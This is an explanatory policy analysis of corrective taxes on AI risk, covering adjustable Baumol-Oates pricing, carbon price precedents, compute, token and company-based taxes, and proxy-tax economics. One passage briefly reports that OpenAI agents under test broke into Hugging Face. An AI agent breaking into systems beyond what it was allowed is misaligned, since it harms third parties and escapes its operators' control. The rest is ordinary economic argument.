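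Baumol and Oates gave two reasons to doubt that anyone could calculate a corrective tax. First, pollution harms so many people, in ways as hard to value as illness and ugliness, that nobody could add up the damage. Second, the tax should equal the marginal damage after polluters have adjusted to it, which may differ from the marginal damage today. Suppose each unit of a factory's output does 50 cents of damage now, but would do only 20 cents once the factory had installed the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would reduce output too much. Officials would therefore have to estimate the harm in conditions nobody has yet seen.

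### Finding the price by trial and error

Reaching a target takes much less information. After each period, officials compare pollution with the target and apply a rule:

new price = old price + *k* × overshoot

The overshoot is the amount by which pollution exceeds the target, and *k* determines how much the price changes for a given overshoot. If pollution is below the target, the overshoot is negative and the price falls.

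Suppose two factories each emit 10 units of smoke, and the town will accept 14 in total, so they must cut 6. Cutting *a* units costs factory A *a*² dollars, and cutting *b* units costs factory B 2*b*² dollars. Officials know neither formula. They start with a tax of $4 per unit. A's marginal cost of cutting is 2*a*, so it cuts 2 units, after which further cuts would cost more than the tax. B's is 4*b*, so it cuts 1. Total smoke is then 17 units, which is 3 over the target. Officials raise the tax by *k* dollars for each excess unit, so if *k* is 4/3, the new tax is $8. A then cuts 4 units and B cuts 2, which meets the target.

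Officials would be lucky to choose 4/3 for *k*. If *k* is 1, the price goes from $4 to $7 to $7.75 and gradually rises to $8. If *k* is 2, the price goes from $4 to $10, then $7, then $8.50, and settles after some swings. If *k* is 3, it goes from $4 to $13, then $1.75, and the swings keep growing. Baumol and Oates expected experience to teach officials roughly what price a target needs. They also warned that repeated changes are expensive, because firms have to adapt each time or pay for equipment flexible enough to handle them.

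### Why a single price is cheapest

At a price of $8, the cuts cost A $16 and B $8, or $24 in total. If the town had instead ordered each firm to cut 3 units, the cost would have been $9 plus $18, or $27. When A cuts *a* units and B cuts the remaining 6 − *a*, the total cost is

*a*² + 2(6 − *a*)² = 24 + 3(*a* − 4)²

so every split except 4 and 2 costs more than $24.

Baumol and Oates proved the same result for any number of firms. Each firm cuts until its marginal cost equals the price. All firms face the same price, so their marginal costs end up equal, and moving some of the cutting from one firm to another can't save money. This holds even if the firms don't maximise profits, because a company that cares only about growth or market share will still want to produce its output cheaply. In one case that Baumol and Oates cite, a uniform charge would have achieved a given water quality for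 about half the cost of direct controls.

The result has two limits that matter for AI. It assumes that no firm can influence the price, which is doubtful when there are only a few leading developers. It also shows how to reach a given target cheaply, but not which target to choose. If the town should have asked for a cut of 3 units, which would have cost $6, the other $18 is wasted.

### Carbon prices in practice

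In 2009 Britain began using its emissions targets to set the carbon price in its policy assessments. Nobody is charged this price; officials use it to value each tonne of carbon dioxide that a policy, such as a new road, would add or save. They had previously used an estimate of the damage each tonne causes, which was £25.50 in 2007 and rose by 2% a year. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) replaced this with the cost of the cuts Britain would need to meet its targets. The main reason was uncertainty, since damage estimates ran from zero to over £1,000 per tonne of carbon, or about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The department also argued that damage might jump at unknown tipping points, which favours setting a limit first.

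The new values were £60 a tonne in 2020 for emissions outside the European carbon market, and £70 in 2030 and £200 in 2050 for all emissions, each with a margin of 50% either way. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a value of £273 for 2025, with the same margin, rising to £398 by 2050. Some of the increase is inflation, but Britain has also tightened its 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero. A target-based value can change as much as a damage estimate, because it changes whenever politicians choose a different target.

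Switzerland used an adjustment rule for an actual tax, its levy on fossil fuels burned for heat. The schedule below comes from droit-bilingue.ch's reprint of the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012).

| Year of emissions | Threshold, as a share of 1990 emissions | Levy per tonne if emissions exceed it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 79% | 60 francs | 2014 |
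| 2014 | 76% | 72 francs | 2016 |
| 2014 | 78% | 84 francs | 2016 |
| 2016 | 73% | 96 francs | 2018 |
| 2016 | 76% | 120 francs | 2018 |
| 2020 | 67% | 120 francs | 2022 |

A larger miss led to a larger increase in the levy, much as in the rule with *k*. According to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics*, officials adjusted emissions for the weather before comparing them with the thresholds, so a mild winter could not make a missed target look met. Swissinfo reported that emissions in 2020 were 31% below the 1990 level, short of the required 33%, and the levy rose from 96 to 120 francs.

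The increases then stopped. Swiss voters had rejected a law that would have raised the levy to about $231 a ton, according to ZME Science's *Swiss voters say no to carbon tax hike and further climate change*, and current law plans no further rises. An automatic rule can raise a price only as far as legislators and voters allow. A senior Swiss environment official expects the country to miss its 2030 climate targets by a significant margin, Swissinfo reported, though those targets also cover emissions outside the levy, such as those from cars.

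The first price probably matters more than the later adjustments. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* describes a model of a 2018 US bill that would have added $2 to a carbon tax every two years if total emissions were over target. In the model, this rule raised the chance of meeting the target from 54% to 72%, at an extra cost of about $1 per ton of emissions avoided. Small, frequent changes generally worked better than large, rare ones. But if the starting price was far too low, adjustments were unlikely to make up for it.

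*A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon* (Kaufman, Barron and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to choose that first price. A government picks a year for reaching net zero emissions and a path to get there. It then uses an economic model to estimate the price that would keep the country on the path for the next decade or so, and repeats the exercise periodically. The paper's summary, *Net Zero Carbon Prices*, puts the US price for 2025 at $32 a ton for net zero in 2060, $52 for 2050 and $93 for 2040.

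In *Net zero-consistent carbon pricing*, Kaufman and colleagues estimate that meeting a 2050 net-zero target would take a carbon price of $34 to $64 a ton, depending on assumptions about oil prices, other climate policies and similar factors. That range is much narrower than the range of estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, which runs from below zero to over $2,000, although they warn that their results come from one model of one country. They could also draw on decades of evidence about how people respond to fuel prices. AI developers have never faced a tax on training compute, so a first price for AI would be closer to a guess.

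### The damage estimate inside a target

Choosing a target still requires a judgment about harm. When the town accepts 14 units of smoke, the last reductions cost $8 per unit, so officials have in effect decided that avoiding a unit of smoke is worth about $8. If they had accepted 17 units, the figure would have been $4. The Department of Energy and Climate Change noted in 2009 that any decision on a policy puts an implicit value on carbon. The objection is that a target lets officials act on a damage estimate without having to state or defend it.

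Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) criticise target-based carbon values on related grounds. Such a value measures the cost of cutting emissions and ignores the benefits. It also depends on a political choice of target. The first Trump administration had no net zero target, so its value would have been zero. Even with a fixed target, analysts can choose assumptions that produce a convenient number. British analysts got a lower value by assuming that Britain would buy emission cuts from other countries after 2030. A target also doesn't guarantee precision, since estimates of the carbon price needed to limit warming to 1.5°C range from $135 to $5,500 a ton.

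Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues defend this approach in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (2022). They argue that governments already compare costs and benefits, explicitly or implicitly, when they choose a target. Countries agreed to limit warming because they thought that more warming posed unacceptable risks, which they could avoid at an acceptable cost. Stern and colleagues think the usual damage models are a worse guide, because the models leave out extreme risks and can't include dangers that nobody has foreseen.

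This is a good reply if the people choosing the target have evidence of how much risk each possible target would leave, as climate negotiators did. The British department's paper included estimates that stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million would leave a 54% chance of more than 2°C of warming, and that 550 would leave an 82% chance. Nobody can say with similar confidence how the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on a year's growth in capability or compute.

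Baumol and Oates would use targets sparingly, because officials who know too little to calculate a tax can't be sure what a target will do either. They wanted clear evidence that an activity does serious harm and that reducing it is not too expensive. Where the evidence was clear, they thought rejecting a target for being imperfect was "a kind of perverse perfectionism". People disagree about whether AI meets either condition. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten may find almost any reduction worthwhile, while a person whose estimate is one in 100,000 may be mainly concerned about the medicines it would delay.

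Still, once trial and error had settled the price, legislators would know roughly what the last unit of reduction cost and could decide whether it was worth paying. Baumol and Oates suggest tightening a target that turns out to be unexpectedly cheap to meet, and the same reasoning would support loosening an expensive one.

### Possible targets for AI

Applying the method to AI means extrapolating from pollution policy. The AI Futures Project's plan uses similar feedback, adjusting compute rules according to measured capability, but it changes how companies must divide their compute instead of setting a price. A price would need its own target, and the obvious choices are total compute, capability growth and assessed risk.

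Total compute is the easiest target to check. Officials could add up the operations in large training runs every quarter from the records of developers and cloud companies. But they could also use those records to enforce a cap, by issuing tradable permits that add up to the target. In the smoke example, the town could issue 14 permits, and trading would set their price at $8 each without any trial and error by officials. An adjustable charge would avoid sudden jumps in the price of a permit, but it would reach the target less reliably.

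The method is more useful when officials can observe the target but can't hand out shares of it. Baumol and Oates wanted to charge factories for the waste they discharged in order to meet a target for the condition of the river. A government could similarly charge for training compute to meet a target for growth in a capability index.

Suppose the target is 10 ECI points a year, the charge starts at $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and *k* is $0.20 per point. If the best score rises by 15 points in the first year, the overshoot is 5 and the charge increases to $2. A developer that trains a model with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP then owes $72 million instead of $36 million. If growth slows to 12 points in the second year, the next charge is $2.40.

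Adjusting the price would partly correct a weakness of a fixed compute tax. When better training methods let developers get more capability from each operation, the index grows faster and the charge per operation rises, so officials don't have to estimate how quickly the methods are improving.

But the charge can control growth only if growth depends on taxed compute. If developers kept gaining 15 points a year by improving their algorithms, the charge would rise by $1 every year without slowing them down.

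The index could also stay on target while a model acquired a dangerous skill that the index barely measured. Baumol and Oates noticed a similar problem with a common measure of water pollution, the oxygen that waste uses up as it decomposes. Some inorganic poisons don't decompose, so waste that contains them can still get a good score.

Assessed risk is closer to what people care about, and outside assessors could update their estimates every month. Officials would have to decide how much risk to accept, but they wouldn't have to put a price on deaths. But the result would depend on who the assessors were, as with the AI Futures Project's risk cap. The charge could fall because a less worried assessor replaced a more worried one, even if no developer had changed anything.

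Whatever the target, officials would have to react faster than Switzerland did when it based its 2022 levy on 2020 emissions. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 a growth rate of 15 ECI points a year. At that rate, a two-year delay would allow a rise of 30 points, roughly equivalent to a 64-fold increase in the time horizon.

More frequent checks would give erratic results, because the best score depends on a few major releases. The index might show no growth in one quarter and eight points in the next. Resources for the Future found that comparing total emissions since the start of a policy with the total allowed avoids reacting to ordinary fluctuations. An AI rule could use cumulative growth in the same way. If the index rose by 15 points in the first year instead of 10, growth would have to slow to 5 points in the second to get back on track.

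### When an overshoot is permanent

Setting the price by trial and error is acceptable for a river because the water can recover after factories discharge less. It is riskier for carbon dioxide because, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* points out, much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, and by the time its effects are apparent, stopping emissions cannot reverse them. With AI, even one overshoot could be irreversible. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen, raising the charge next quarter will not remove the copies from people's computers.

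Most overshoots would probably be less serious. If capability grew by 12 points instead of 10 and the new models were available only through monitored services, officials would still have time to raise the charge. But they could not tell in advance which overshoots would be serious.

As a precaution, the town can start with a price that is too high and lower it. If it starts at $12, firm A cuts 6 units and firm B cuts 3, so total smoke is 11 units. With a *k* of 1, the price falls to $9 and then $8.25, and smoke never exceeds 14 units. With a *k* of 2, the price falls straight to $6 and smoke rises to 15.5, so the town also needs to lower the price slowly. Starting high also makes the first period's cuts cost $54 instead of $24. For AI, a high starting charge might stop some harmless and valuable training runs, and officials would need some idea of the right price to know that they had started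 above it.

As another precaution, two American carbon tax bills included a backstop that would have allowed or required the Environmental Protection Agency to go back to regulating emissions directly if the adjusted tax missed its goals. Waiting for a missed goal would be too late to prevent a permanent harm, so a hard cap on each training run would have to apply from the beginning, with the charge discouraging growth below it. The cap would then be the main protection against catastrophe, and the charge would mostly affect how quickly and at what cost developers approached the cap.

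### Developers that can move the price

Because the price depends on what firms do, a large firm can try to influence it. If the firm cuts more than the current price justifies, it reduces the overshoot and so lowers the price it pays later. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) studied the adjustment rule with this incentive in mind in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*.

In the smoke example, suppose the price is $4 and firm B cuts 1 unit as before, but firm A cuts 5 instead of 2. The town meets its target, so the price stays at $4. A pays $25 for its cuts and $20 in tax on its remaining 5 units, for a total of $45, compared with $64 at a price of $8. B gains even more without extra effort, because its total falls from $72 to $38. But the cuts now cost $27 instead of $24, so the town no longer reaches its target at the lowest cost.

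If every firm is identical and plans ahead like this, the long-run price is lower than it would be with short-sighted firms by

*kX* / (*Nr*)

where *X* is the target, *N* is the number of firms and *r* is the rate at which they discount future profits. (The price can't fall below zero.) With five firms instead of 100, the reduction is 20 times as large. A higher *k* also increases it, so a government that reacts quickly to overshoots gives firms a stronger reason to manipulate the price.

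Vossler and colleagues tested the rule on 160 students who played the part of polluting firms. In the later rounds, pollution met the target on average in every version of the game. The tax rates varied widely, which was consistent with some students planning ahead and others not. So strategic firms may reduce the revenue and raise the cost, but they don't necessarily prevent the target from being met.

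Meeting the target on average is less reassuring for AI. A developer could train little for a year, wait for the charge to fall, and then do one enormous run at the lower rate. It could also delay testing its best model so that the index understates how fast capability is growing.

A government could remove the reward for waiting by publishing a schedule in which the rate depends on the current total. A developer planning an enormous run would then know that it would immediately raise its own rate. Karp (2025) shows in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* that such a schedule can produce an efficient result when there are only a few strategic polluters. But Karp's model covers a single period and includes a damage curve, and officials choose a target to avoid having to estimate one. They could instead make the rate rise steeply near the target, but the steeper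 the rise, the more the schedule would work like a cap.

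## The case for charging companies or usage, or for no special tax

Officials usually have to measure something about AI models or the compute behind them, whether they estimate the harm or adjust a price until they meet a target. Some researchers would rather regulate the whole company, which is easier to identify. Others would tax AI services when customers buy them. Many economists think AI should not have a special tax.

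### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on advanced AI should apply to large developers, whichever models they build. In their example, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Supporters of charging companies think a model is a poor unit to regulate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many of the most advanced models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training. Officials who count compute must also decide whether to include failed runs and the compute used to produce artificial training data. They would not have to decide this if they used a company's research budget, which includes both.

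Some dangers also come from the company as a whole. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. A developer might have one very capable model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker one with it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Rules for the company can require it to guard its secrets, vet its staff and report regularly on what all its models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to bank regulation, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky.

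One objection to charging companies by size is that size is a less direct measure of danger than compute. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that, for a given type of model, training compute is strongly correlated with capability. A research budget pays for salaries and abandoned projects as well as compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $70 million, so a lean company could do several such runs a year and still spend well below $1 billion.

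Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would miss dangerous models from smaller companies if the most worrying capabilities spread widely, and admit they don't have a very good answer. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own. They are less worried that a developer might split itself up to stay under the limit, because American law can already treat companies under common control as one.

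A law can also combine the two approaches by covering any company that has trained at least one model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and regulating everything risky the company does. California and New York already combine a compute threshold with a revenue test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to use research spending as a trigger for regulation, but it would make a bad tax base. Under a 10% tax, a developer that spent another $50 million on safety research would owe another $5 million. A tax on revenue would avoid that problem but, like Konya and colleagues' formula, would miss dangerous models that earn nothing.

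### Charging for use

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI models. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research into a version based on sales. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents for each dollar of tokens it sold. The money would go to the customer's country, even if the data centre is elsewhere. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, and smaller AI companies would be exempt.

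Cloud companies would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Auditors would look inside the model only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues concede that auditors would have to do this for now, because nobody has made the other two methods work.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP because tokens track the economic value of AI's work more steadily. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to produce them with half the compute. The website is worth as much as before, but a tax per FLOP would fall by half, while a fixed tax per token would stay the same. However, the token tax they give as an example is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall by half if competition halved the price of those tokens.

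Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a token tax in the House in August, in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, a large developer would owe whichever is greater:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process
- 3% of its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with related companies

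Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax AI developers 3% of their AI revenue or 2% of the value of their tokens, whichever is greater. A developer with $10 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth $12 billion would owe $300 million, because 2% of $12 billion is only $240 million. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said the bill uses two measures to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The rates would rise once unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, passed 5%. The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing and child care. If a company used a model that anyone can download to cut its workforce costs, that company would pay the tax, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

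If two models each took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, a tax on training compute treats them alike, even if one has 1,000 users and the other has 100 million. A tax on use would charge more for the second model, and harms such as fraud and misinformation probably depend heavily on the number of users. It would also cover the extra computing that a model does when it works longer on a question, which is an increasingly important source of capability.

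But a token tax is the same for good and bad uses. Suppose a ransomware gang spends $1,000 on tokens for an attack that costs the victim $2 million. A 10% tax passed on in full would add $100 to the gang's costs, which would hardly discourage it, and a hospital that bought the same number of tokens would pay the same $100. Adding a safeguard would reduce the developer's tax only if the developer lost the gang as a customer.

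A token tax also comes too late for some of the worst dangers. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there were no sales to tax. A thief who steals a model will not pay the tax, and Irwin and colleagues have not found a way to tax companies that quietly run their own copies of free models. Faivre and Cen suggest charging for use when harm grows with use, and closer to development when harm is hard to reverse. By that reasoning, a token tax might suit fraud, but it is a poor fit for catastrophic risk. Irwin and colleagues propose the tax for economic problems, such as falling wages and lost tax revenue.

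### The rule against taxing inputs

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) relies mainly on a result from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should not tax intermediate goods, the things businesses buy to make other things. Suppose a drug company can screen a set of chemicals with $100 of computing or $110 of laboratory work. It chooses computing, but if the government adds a 20% tax, computing costs $120 and the company switches to the laboratory. The screening now uses $10 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. A $20 tax on the finished drug would raise money without giving the company a reason to choose the more expensive method.

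Irwin and colleagues try to respect this rule by exempting sales to businesses. Albrecht thinks a tax with this exemption is just a sales tax on consumer AI services. It would also miss most of the automation that worries its supporters, because a company that replaces its call centre with AI is a business customer.

The rule has an exception for externalities. Suppose the $100 of computing also does $15 of harm to other people. Its full cost is then $115, so the laboratory is cheaper for society, and a $15 tax leads the company to choose it. If the harm is only $5, computing is still cheaper at $105, and a $5 tax correctly leaves the company's choice unchanged. The case for a corrective tax on an input therefore depends on how much harm the input does.

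Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle but points out that it could justify a subsidy. Companies that use computing may help others by making chips cheaper or by leading to inventions they do not profit from. If $100 of computing did $15 of harm and brought $20 of benefits to others, the right policy would be a $5 subsidy. Albrecht doubts that anyone could measure these effects well enough to set a subsidy, and distrusts arguments from externalities in general.

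This is a good argument against taxing all computing, most of which is used for harmless things such as weather forecasts. It is weaker against a charge on the few largest training runs, where the catastrophic risk is probably concentrated. Albrecht also asks whether a compute tax would cover a graphics chip running a video game, or a phone correcting someone's spelling. A charge that started at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would not affect either.

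### Productivity and relocation

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the American technology policy institute ITIF, argues that the United States needs AI to raise productivity. Official projections put productivity growth at 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas in the 1960s it often exceeded 3%. Over ten years, 1.4% growth raises output per hour by about 15%, and 3% growth by about 34%. A compute tax would make AI more expensive, and ITIF expects small firms to be the most likely to go without AI.

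That cost is real, but it depends on which tax is used. A charge on all AI use would affect every firm that buys AI, while a charge on the largest training runs would affect those firms only through higher prices or slower improvement in AI. ITIF also does not count any reduction in catastrophic risk as a benefit.

ITIF also expects a tax to push investment abroad, and says companies are already looking for data centre sites in other countries. Brazil and Mexico have become popular, and the United Arab Emirates wants to be a hub. Albrecht likewise expects training runs to move to Canada or the Gulf.

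Relocation is an even more serious problem for a tax meant to reduce danger than for one meant to raise money. If the factory in the earlier example moved away, the town would lose the tax but at least have clean air. If a developer trains a dangerous model abroad, Americans are still exposed to it, and American officials may have less control over it. A government could reduce the incentive to move by charging for the training compute of every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained. But that would not cover a foreign model that its developer gave away or kept for its own use.

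People who oppose a special tax on AI could still support other changes, such as making developers pay for actual harm through the courts. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, favors taxing consumption more broadly and reforming unemployment insurance. The Tax Policy Center favors taxing income from capital more effectively, since much of the gain from AI is likely to go to investors.

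Treating AI like any other industry could also mean ending its existing tax breaks. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to start by removing data centre subsidies. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of that was for AI.

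### Taxes for revenue and jobs

Most American proposals in 2026 were meant to raise money, protect workers or compensate the neighbours of data centres. The proposals below come from Leddy and from Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

| Sponsor | What the tax would apply to | Suggested use of the proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | Public jobs |
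| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data centre operators' receipts | Help for displaced workers and affected communities |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands and waste clean-up |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Ownership of large AI companies, through a one-time 50% tax | Shares in the companies for Americans |

Ramzanali's survey of 34 taxes discusses similar aims, including making AI companies pay their fair share, covering the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, and discouraging layoffs. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if AI replaced many workers, the government could lose revenue even as the economy grew.

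ITIF thinks AI is very unlikely to reduce tax revenue. It calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before revenue declined. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1% a year. That record is reassuring only if AI resembles earlier technologies, which the two sides dispute. Either way, AI's effect on tax revenue has little bearing on whether to tax the risk of a catastrophe.

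### Why a good revenue base can be a bad corrective base

A tax meant to raise money needs a large, stable base that is slow to shrink. A corrective tax needs a base closely tied to the harm, and it is working well if that base shrinks because people have found safer ways to do things.

With a tax of $45 per tonne, equal to the harm, the factory owner emits six tonnes and pays $270. If the town only wanted money, it would do better to charge $59. The owner would then emit five tonnes and pay $295, but would spend $50 on filtering out a tonne that would have done $45 of harm. If somebody invented a filter that removed any tonne for $20, the owner would remove all ten, and the revenue would fall to zero at either rate. That would be a success if the town wanted clean air, but a problem if it was relying on the money to pay teachers.

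The Tax Policy Center notes that a tax on true windfall profits would not discourage investment in AI. That makes the tax attractive as a source of revenue, but it also means the tax would give developers no reason to build safer models.

Casar's bill is also designed around the need for money. Its rates would rise with unemployment, even if an ordinary recession caused the job losses, because the jobs programme would then need more funding. A corrective tax's rate would rise only if each token did more harm.

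Albrecht's objection that compute is too narrow a tax base is likewise mainly about revenue. A narrow base needs a high rate to raise much money, and doubling a tax rate roughly quadruples the economic waste. But this calculation treats all the activity that the tax prevents as a loss, whereas the factory's $45 tax prevented harm worth more than the cost of filtering. A narrow corrective tax could be worthwhile even if it raised almost nothing.

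A revenue tax could still reduce danger, depending on how the money was spent. Faivre and Cen suggest using AI taxes to fund oversight, and report that CAISI, the federal agency that tests advanced models, could receive at most $10 million in 2026. The developer that owed $300 million under Casar's formula would alone pay 30 times that, but the bill would send all of it to the jobs programme.

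## How well training compute tracks danger

Training compute is a proxy for danger, and a corrective tax on a proxy works less well than a tax on the harm itself. Economists have worked out that how much less effective it is depends on how much harm varies among activities that owe the same tax, and on who cuts back when the rate rises.

### One rate for unequal harms

Peter Diamond, one of the two economists behind the rule against taxing inputs, studied this problem for congested facilities such as roads. A toll may charge every driver the same amount, although some drivers delay other people more than others do. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that if demand depends only on price, the best single charge is a weighted average of the harms:

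*t* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here *h* is the harm each person does per unit, and *s* is the number of units that person gives up when the charge rises by $1.

Suppose a unit of compute does $1 of expected harm when careful developers use it and $5 when lax developers do. If the tax rises by $1 per unit, careful developers use 30 fewer units and lax ones use 10 fewer. The best single rate is then (30 × $1 + 10 × $5) / 40, or $2 per unit. If the tax didn't change how much compute lax developers used, the best rate would be $1, because a higher one would only discourage careful developers too much.

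The best charge can even be zero. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of course notes on Diamond's paper, gives an example with two drivers, one who cares about the toll and one who cares about congestion. A toll takes the first driver off the road, the emptier road attracts the second, and the second driver's extra trips make the first worse off. With the numbers in the notes, any toll does more harm than good. A compute tax could have a similar effect if careful developers trained less and a reckless competitor took the chips and customers they gave up.

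### What R² says about a proxy tax

A regulator could test how good a proxy is by plotting the harm from each activity against the proxy and drawing the best-fitting straight line. R² is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, R² also measures how much good a tax on the proxy does.

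An ideal tax charges each product exactly the harm it does. A flat tax charges every product the average harm. A proxy tax charges a fixed amount plus a rate times the proxy, both set by the line of best fit. R² is the proxy tax's gain over the flat tax, as a share of the ideal tax's gain over the flat tax. It does not measure the proxy tax's gain over having no tax.

The model covers a competitive market with no other market failure, no technological change and no new products. Jacobsen and colleagues also assume that:

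- The harm from one more unit of each product stays the same whatever the tax.
- Demand responds to taxes in a straight line over the range between the ideal tax and the actual one.
- The errors in the tax, meaning the gaps between each product's tax and its harm, are unrelated to how strongly demand for the product responds to its own price. Products that are closer substitutes also do not tend to have more similar errors.

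Take four types of training run, with compute in units of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and money in millions of dollars. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Compute | Expected harm | Best linear tax | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 too high |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 too high |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 too low |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 too high |

The line of best fit is 0.5 + 0.6 × compute, so each extra unit of compute adds $0.6 million to the tax. The squared errors add up to 4.2. A flat tax of $2 million, the average harm, would have squared errors of 1, 1, 4 and 0, or 6 in total. R² is therefore 1 − 4.2/6, or 0.3. The tax collects the right total, $8 million, but splits it wrongly among the developers. The developer of run C, the most dangerous run, pays $1.7 million too little, and the others together pay $1.7 million too much.

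Suppose each $1 million of tax makes developers do one fewer run of each type. An error of x million dollars in the tax then wastes x²/2 million dollars. The waste is $3 million under the flat tax, $2.1 million under the compute tax and zero under the ideal tax, so switching from the flat tax to the compute tax saves $0.9 million of a possible $3 million.

With no tax, the waste would be $11 million. The flat tax avoids $8 million of that, and basing the tax on compute avoids only another $0.9 million, so most of the benefit comes from charging for these runs at all. A charge per FLOP with no fixed part would do slightly worse than the best line, with about $2.2 million of waste at its best rate of about $0.77 million per unit.

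If developers doing run C ignored the tax, the regulator should ignore C when drawing the line, for the same reason as in Diamond's formula. The best rate would then fall from 0.6 to about 0.36, even though C would be just as dangerous. Jacobsen and colleagues show that R² overstates the gain if products with similar values of the proxy are closer substitutes, which seems likely for training runs of similar size. The model also assumes that a developer can cancel a run but not redesign it to use less compute.

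Jacobsen and colleagues' 2018 working paper applies the method to cars. A car's official fuel consumption is a good guide to its carbon emissions per mile, but some car models last for many more miles than others, so fuel consumption explained only 29% of the variation in lifetime emissions. In another test, a policy based on older fuel ratings, which were noisier because the laboratory test was imperfect, still achieved more than 95% of the possible gain. Leaving out an important factor did much more damage than measuring imprecisely. Training compute is more like the first case, because officials can count operations fairly well but the count leaves out data quality, training methods, safeguards and users.

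### How fast the necessary compute falls

Two models that would owe the same tax on training compute can differ in capability because of their training methods alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

A 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they use quite different methods.

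Ho and colleagues first measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same. They then calculated how far each year's best models exceeded the capability that their compute alone would predict. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the estimate depends heavily on which Llama family they use.

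MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks how quickly the least training compute needed to reach each score on a capability index has fallen. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence.) The median rate of decline across scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

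*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) takes a third approach, using a single regression to compare 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, adjusting for who developed them. It found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. This estimate excludes each company's own techniques.

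| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| MIRI | 20×, as a forecast for the next year | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5×, shared methods only | – |
| Epoch AI | 10×, as a best guess from the literature | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

The ranges are so wide partly because developers often do not publish how much compute they used, and partly because a few models can dominate the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that, taken literally, this would be a yearly improvement of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million-fold.

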